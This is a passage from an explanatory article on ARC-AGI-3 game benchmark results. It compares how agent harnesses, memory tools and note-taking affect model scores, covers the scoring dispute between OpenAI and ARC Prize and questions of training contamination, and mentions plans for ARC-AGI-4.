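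ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. They replace a grid of 4,096 cells with the few facts that matter for the next moves, which is especially useful when the harness discards everything else. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

An accurate note about the current position doesn't show that the model can predict what will happen next. ARC Prize found better evidence of prediction when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. A wrong prediction would have revealed a mistake in Astra's account of the rules. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results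 as the combined performance of the model and its software.

### AVO and the public games

An elaborate harness can raise scores more than the two settings OpenAI tested. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% and completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

AVO is a general coding agent. The model inspects what it has, makes a plan, carries it out and evaluates the result, while the harness maintains a lasting memory and a set of tools. A separate supervisor monitors progress and can intervene when it stalls. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics processors, where it explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions of the code. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA changed only the tools that connect the agent to the task and the way it evaluates results, so AVO's success cannot come mainly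 from a design made for these games.

The comparison between 30% and 100% is misleading. The 30% matches the official 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and official scores come from the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so Opus 5 without AVO might also have scored above 30% on the public games. Developers can also study the public games while improving an agent. One contestant, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, found that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

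A fairer comparison uses the same model and games throughout. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and 95.35% in Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which gave Schema some advantage. But most of the 82-point increase must come from the harness, since Sol's weights did not change.

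PRO-LONG stores the whole history in an external log instead of the prompt, and the model retrieves the parts it needs. Strands Agents used this method in its own agent and reports scores similar to those of Schema and another specialised harness, with between 4.2 and 5.8 times fewer tokens. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 contest's main paper prize for the same kind of approach, in which the model uses code to search a complete record of the game.

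### Building a memory offline

Programs entered in the ARC-AGI-3 contest had to run without internet access, so entrants could not use a provider's memory features. They used open models and built their own ways to preserve what those models learned. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

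The Duck, an earlier Tufa Labs entry, won a prize for the best entry up to the end of June. According to ARC Prize, it used a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python. The harness stored the game state in Python variables and let the model view the board as a picture, as text or one region at a time. It dropped old messages to make room for new ones, much like the official harness that OpenAI criticised. But the model's programs could also store information in variables, so the model did not have to rely on its messages alone.

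Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools and better when left to improvise. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that additions to a harness can be counterproductive because extra descriptions take up space in the prompt, extra checks use computing power, and extra experiments use up actions. A change may correct the model's next reply without helping it complete more levels.

Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, used files to keep what the agent learned. Tufa's 72.56% is a final result, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The agent tests an idea about a game with a short batch of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any programs worth reusing. The files remain available after earlier messages are gone from the prompt.

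The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that mistakenly treated the plus in ls20 as collected. A file of rejected ideas would help keep the model from repeating such a mistake many moves later, but the model still has to devise the experiment that exposes the mistake.

The whole system ran on one graphics card for up to nine hours. It did not train its weights on the hidden games, so anything it learned about a particular game had to be in its prompt or its files.

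### A poor setup or a missing ability

OpenAI argues that much of Sol's apparent confusion came from the harness. The human testers kept their memories between moves, and a person who forgot every thought after each key press would probably play badly too. Retained reasoning contains only what the model has already worked out, so it adds no outside information about the game. The Duke University harness, by contrast, included hand-made strategies, which helped Claude Opus 4.6 in one game but not in another. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness tested Sol in conditions it had not been trained for.

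ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs and lets it write down anything. On this view, deciding what to record is part of learning a game, and a model that needs its provider's software to retain information lacks part of that ability. Some earlier results support this view. Opus 4.6 reportedly deleted a useful note about switches in *Pokémon Red*, and models playing Earthborne Rangers filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both score about 97.5% with their providers' features, but Fable scores 31 points more in the Standard harness, possibly because it is better at keeping notes.

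ARC Prize also defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, because every model gets the same interface. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it did, the Standard harness could have put one company's models at a disadvantage.

The Provider Adapter score is the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the model keeps the memory it has in ordinary use. The Standard score also depends on how well the model chooses what to remember and puts it into words. People rarely have to do this during a short game, so a low Standard score is weak evidence that a model cannot learn as a person does. The Standard score is more relevant to tasks too long for any memory to hold, where even a model with compaction has to lose some details.

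But a poor setup cannot explain all the low scores of early 2026. OpenAI reported no rerun of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, so nobody knows how much the two settings would have helped it. Sol had both settings and scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra, with similar features, scored 98.6% on the harder semi-private games. Most of that improvement must come from the model. Schema could raise Sol to a similar level on the public games by making it write and test its rules as programs, but Astra reached that level on the semi-private games without Schema.

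### Whether models had trained on similar games

Training on similar games could explain part of the improvement from one model to the next, but it cannot by itself explain the gap between the two harnesses, because Astra had the same training in both.

Anthropic has not explained Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.2%, according to The Decoder, which considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. Developers can train models on the 25 public games and on any number of new games with the same grid and controls. Chollet and colleagues believe that similar training inflated scores on the two earlier ARC tests, even though the test puzzles were secret. Frieder's system records its agents' play for use in reinforcement learning, and one contest entry used weights trained by reinforcement learning, so such training is practical even for a contestant.

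The semi-private games provide some protection because most of their mechanics differ from those of the public games. But ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the providers of closed models, as with ARC-AGI-2, so it cannot rule out a leak.

Results outside ARC suggest that at least some of Astra's improvement is general. On Learn2Play Bench, which came out after Astra, Astra scored far higher than Sol in the same harness. The benchmark's games use words instead of coloured grids, so practice with ARC-AGI-3's format would probably have helped little.

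Training on many games could also teach a model how to explore, test ideas and infer goals. If it could then do this in games with new mechanics, it would have generalised, although the extra practice would still lower its score under Chollet's formula.

As with the earlier grid puzzles, one could test whether a model relies on the format by changing how the games are displayed while keeping their mechanics the same.

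### The aim of ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same actions always have the same results. Much of the real world is less predictable, and people often have to decide for themselves what is worth achieving. ARC Prize is therefore considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

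Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The benchmark is meant to measure what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.
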